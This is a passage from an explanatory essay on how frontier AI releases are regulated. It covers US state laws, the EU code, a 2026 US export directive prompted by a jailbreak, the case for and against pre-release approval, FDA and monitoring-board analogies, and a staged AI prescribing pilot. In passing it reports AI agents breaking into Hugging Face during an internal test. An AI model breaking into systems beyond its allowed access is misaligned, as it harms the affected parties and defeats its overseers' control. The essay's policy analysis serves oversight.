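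### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws specifically about frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) summarize the main requirements. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None required |
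| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, including how the developer uses outside assessors | Independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of these laws requires permission before a release. A developer that found a serious danger could release the model anyway and still be following its published framework, if the framework allowed this. Illinois auditors will check whether the developer complied with the law, so they could pass a company with a weak framework. The fines are also small relative to these companies' revenue. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

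These laws do let auditors, journalists and courts compare what a company did with what it promised in its published framework. A regulator could also learn from the incident reports that several developers were having the same problem.

The European Union goes further. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. This resembles an ethics board's power to suspend a study, but developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

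### The American dispute over vetting

In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would come much closer to requiring approval. Advanced AI would have to be "proven safe" before release, which he compared to the FDA's review of drugs. On May 21, President Trump declined to sign an earlier version of an executive order on AI because, PBS reported, he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China and everyone else.

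The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified testing process to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

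Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic said that the technique found minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It complied with the directive, but argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but it also said that government should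 be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

The legal basis was doubtful. The order cited a rule about military intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from everywhere. It also treated use of a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this is hard to justify. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had classified cloud computing as a service outside these export rules. The department could reply that people can use a model's answers to train a copy, but people can also reverse-engineer compiled software, and the rules on exports to foreigners inside the United States exclude it.

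A lawsuit challenged the order on June 23, and the department lifted the controls a week later. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. GovConWire lists pre-release access and evaluation among those commitments. The government therefore obtained some of what its executive order had left voluntary through an export dispute.

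An ethics board that suspends a study must give its reasons, and the researchers know the criteria in advance, but Anthropic had neither protection. The voluntary system is not much clearer. Officials finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Sexton uses the episode to argue for mandatory vetting. The directive came after another company made a report to officials who had not been involved in testing the model. The government took no similar action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers about as capable. A law could instead require an independent assessment of whether each model is safe to release before it launches, under published rules that apply equally to everyone. Sexton suggests that either CAISI or licensed private auditors could carry out these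 assessments.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, takes the second route. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. But the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a release whether to block it. Developers would also pay their auditors, the same weakness that independent ethics boards have.

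Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation before the directive, makes the case against. Castro argues that:

- models are information products, closer to software or publishing than to drugs, and American law has long rejected government approval of speech in advance
- federal reviews are slow, with safety reviews of new aircraft taking five to nine years
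- officials could use the power to approve models for political ends
- foreign developers would carry on, and anyone could download the models they published

The comparison with aircraft seems unfair because nobody has proposed a review lasting years, but even 30 days would be a significant delay when Anthropic's last two Fable releases were about two months apart. The comparison with speech fits a chatbot that answers questions better than it fits agents that broke into Hugging Face. Castro's point about foreign models is harder to answer. American vetting would do little about a dangerous model that someone else had already published, so it would be most useful while American developers were ahead.

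The June directive supports both sides of the argument about politics. Castro was right that officials would be tempted to use such a power in ways that looked arbitrary, but they did so without an approval law. A law with written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal would probably restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. It would also make blocking a model routine, so a government that ignored those restraints could do more damage.

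The two agree that CAISI needs more money. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times its budget. The extra money would help with or without mandatory vetting, because an agency that cannot test a model properly shouldn't decide whether it can be released.

### Would drug approval be a better fit?

The decision to release a model resembles the FDA's decision about a drug more than an IRB's decision about a study. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether *approval regulation* would work for frontier models. The paper uses this term for a system in which a product needs a government license that depends at least partly on experiments that meet a minimum standard.

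The FDA controls a drug at several points. A company normally has to notify the agency and wait 30 days before first testing a new drug in people, and the FDA can put the trial on hold. The company then runs trials in stages, usually starting with a small group. Finally, it applies for approval, and the FDA decides whether the results justify selling the drug. Because the agency can refuse, companies have a strong reason to run trials that will convince it.

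A drug company cannot sell a drug if the FDA finds its evidence inadequate, but an AI developer can keep a model on sale even if METR calls its risk report inadequate. Developers therefore lack the drug companies' reason to produce convincing evidence. Drug companies pay fees toward the cost of the FDA's reviews, but they cannot take a rejected drug to a competing American agency, so the fees give them less leverage than a customer has over an independent ethics board.

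Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless think that simply copying the FDA's approval process would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons. One is that the product is hard to define. The FDA approves a particular drug at specified doses for specified conditions, but a frontier model has no such list of uses.

Regulators may not know what kinds of harm to look for from an AI model, let alone how likely each kind is. The harm can also spread to people who never used the model, which gives regulators less chance to learn from early cases.

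Finally, responsibility is divided among companies. One may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may connect it to customers' bank accounts. A license for the original model would not cover what the other two companies did.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests, which could make some of these problems easier to solve. Their objections are stronger against copying the FDA's standards of evidence than against giving someone outside the company the power to refuse a release, since a reviewer can require a narrower launch or better safeguards without being able to estimate every risk. An IRB would have the same trouble defining the product, and under the Common Rule it is also supposed to ignore long-range effects.

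Speed is a more practical obstacle. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within about ten months of accepting it, and a developer might replace its model several times in that period. To keep up, an agency would have to start testing during development and focus on what had changed since the previous version.

### Review after approval

Approval can be wrong even when the evidence looks good. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with these heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The FDA had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for treating irregular heartbeats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) describes a trial that tested whether these two drugs saved lives. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died,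 compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Relying on the heartbeat measurement was the same kind of error as trusting a benchmark that doesn't track the danger.

A data monitoring board discovered this while the trial was still running. Such a board is a small group of independent experts who can compare the treatment groups' results before the researchers can. It usually advises the sponsor to stop a trial rather than ordering it to, but a sponsor would find it hard to justify ignoring clear evidence of extra deaths.

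Monitoring boards usually agree on stopping rules in advance, partly because repeated checks produce false alarms. If a drug has no effect and the board checks the results five times at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one apparently significant result is about 14%. A developer that watches dozens of measures every week would see many more false alarms and could get used to ignoring them. It would do better to write down a few specific limits, such as a number of confirmed cases in which the model helped with a serious attack, and name an outsider who will see the count. For the worst dangers the limit should be low, because an unnecessary pause does much less harm than a missed catastrophe.

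Researchers may not change an approved study until the board has agreed, except to remove an immediate hazard to the subjects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, boards must also set procedures for deciding which studies need someone other than the researchers to confirm that nothing important has changed. Requiring approval for changes would be a good rule for models too, with a developer free to tighten a filter at once but needing a new review before loosening one or giving the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. They recommend automated monitoring for things that change quickly, and periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

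A review just before release comes too late for dangers that arise while the developer is using the model internally. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. The 30-day period in the White House order has the same limitation. It comes before a model goes to outside partners, when the developer may already have been using it for months. Charnock and colleagues note that developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical work and to automate their own research.

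The FDA's check before the first human dose is a better precedent than its final approval. A rule could require a developer to get an outside review before giving a new model access to its own code, computers or training systems. California's law takes a small step in this direction. It requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state doesn't have to approve anything.

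Utah is trying a form of staged release for a much narrower system. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments in October without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

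The stages catch common mistakes before they reach many patients, but they are too small to find rare ones. If the system makes no serious error with the first 100 patients, the upper limit on its error rate is 3% by the rule of three, and if it makes none with the first 500, the limit is 0.6%. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500 (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Missing rare mistakes is probably acceptable for acne creams, since patients can stop using them and most of the harm would be mild.

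A frontier developer could borrow the idea for particular uses. For instance, it could require an engineer to approve the first 100 changes a model makes to a hospital's network settings, then reduce the supervision if the record was good. It could not do the same for a general release, because no team of experts could approve 100 million answers a day. The record from one hospital would also be weak evidence of how the model would behave for someone trying to break into another hospital's network.
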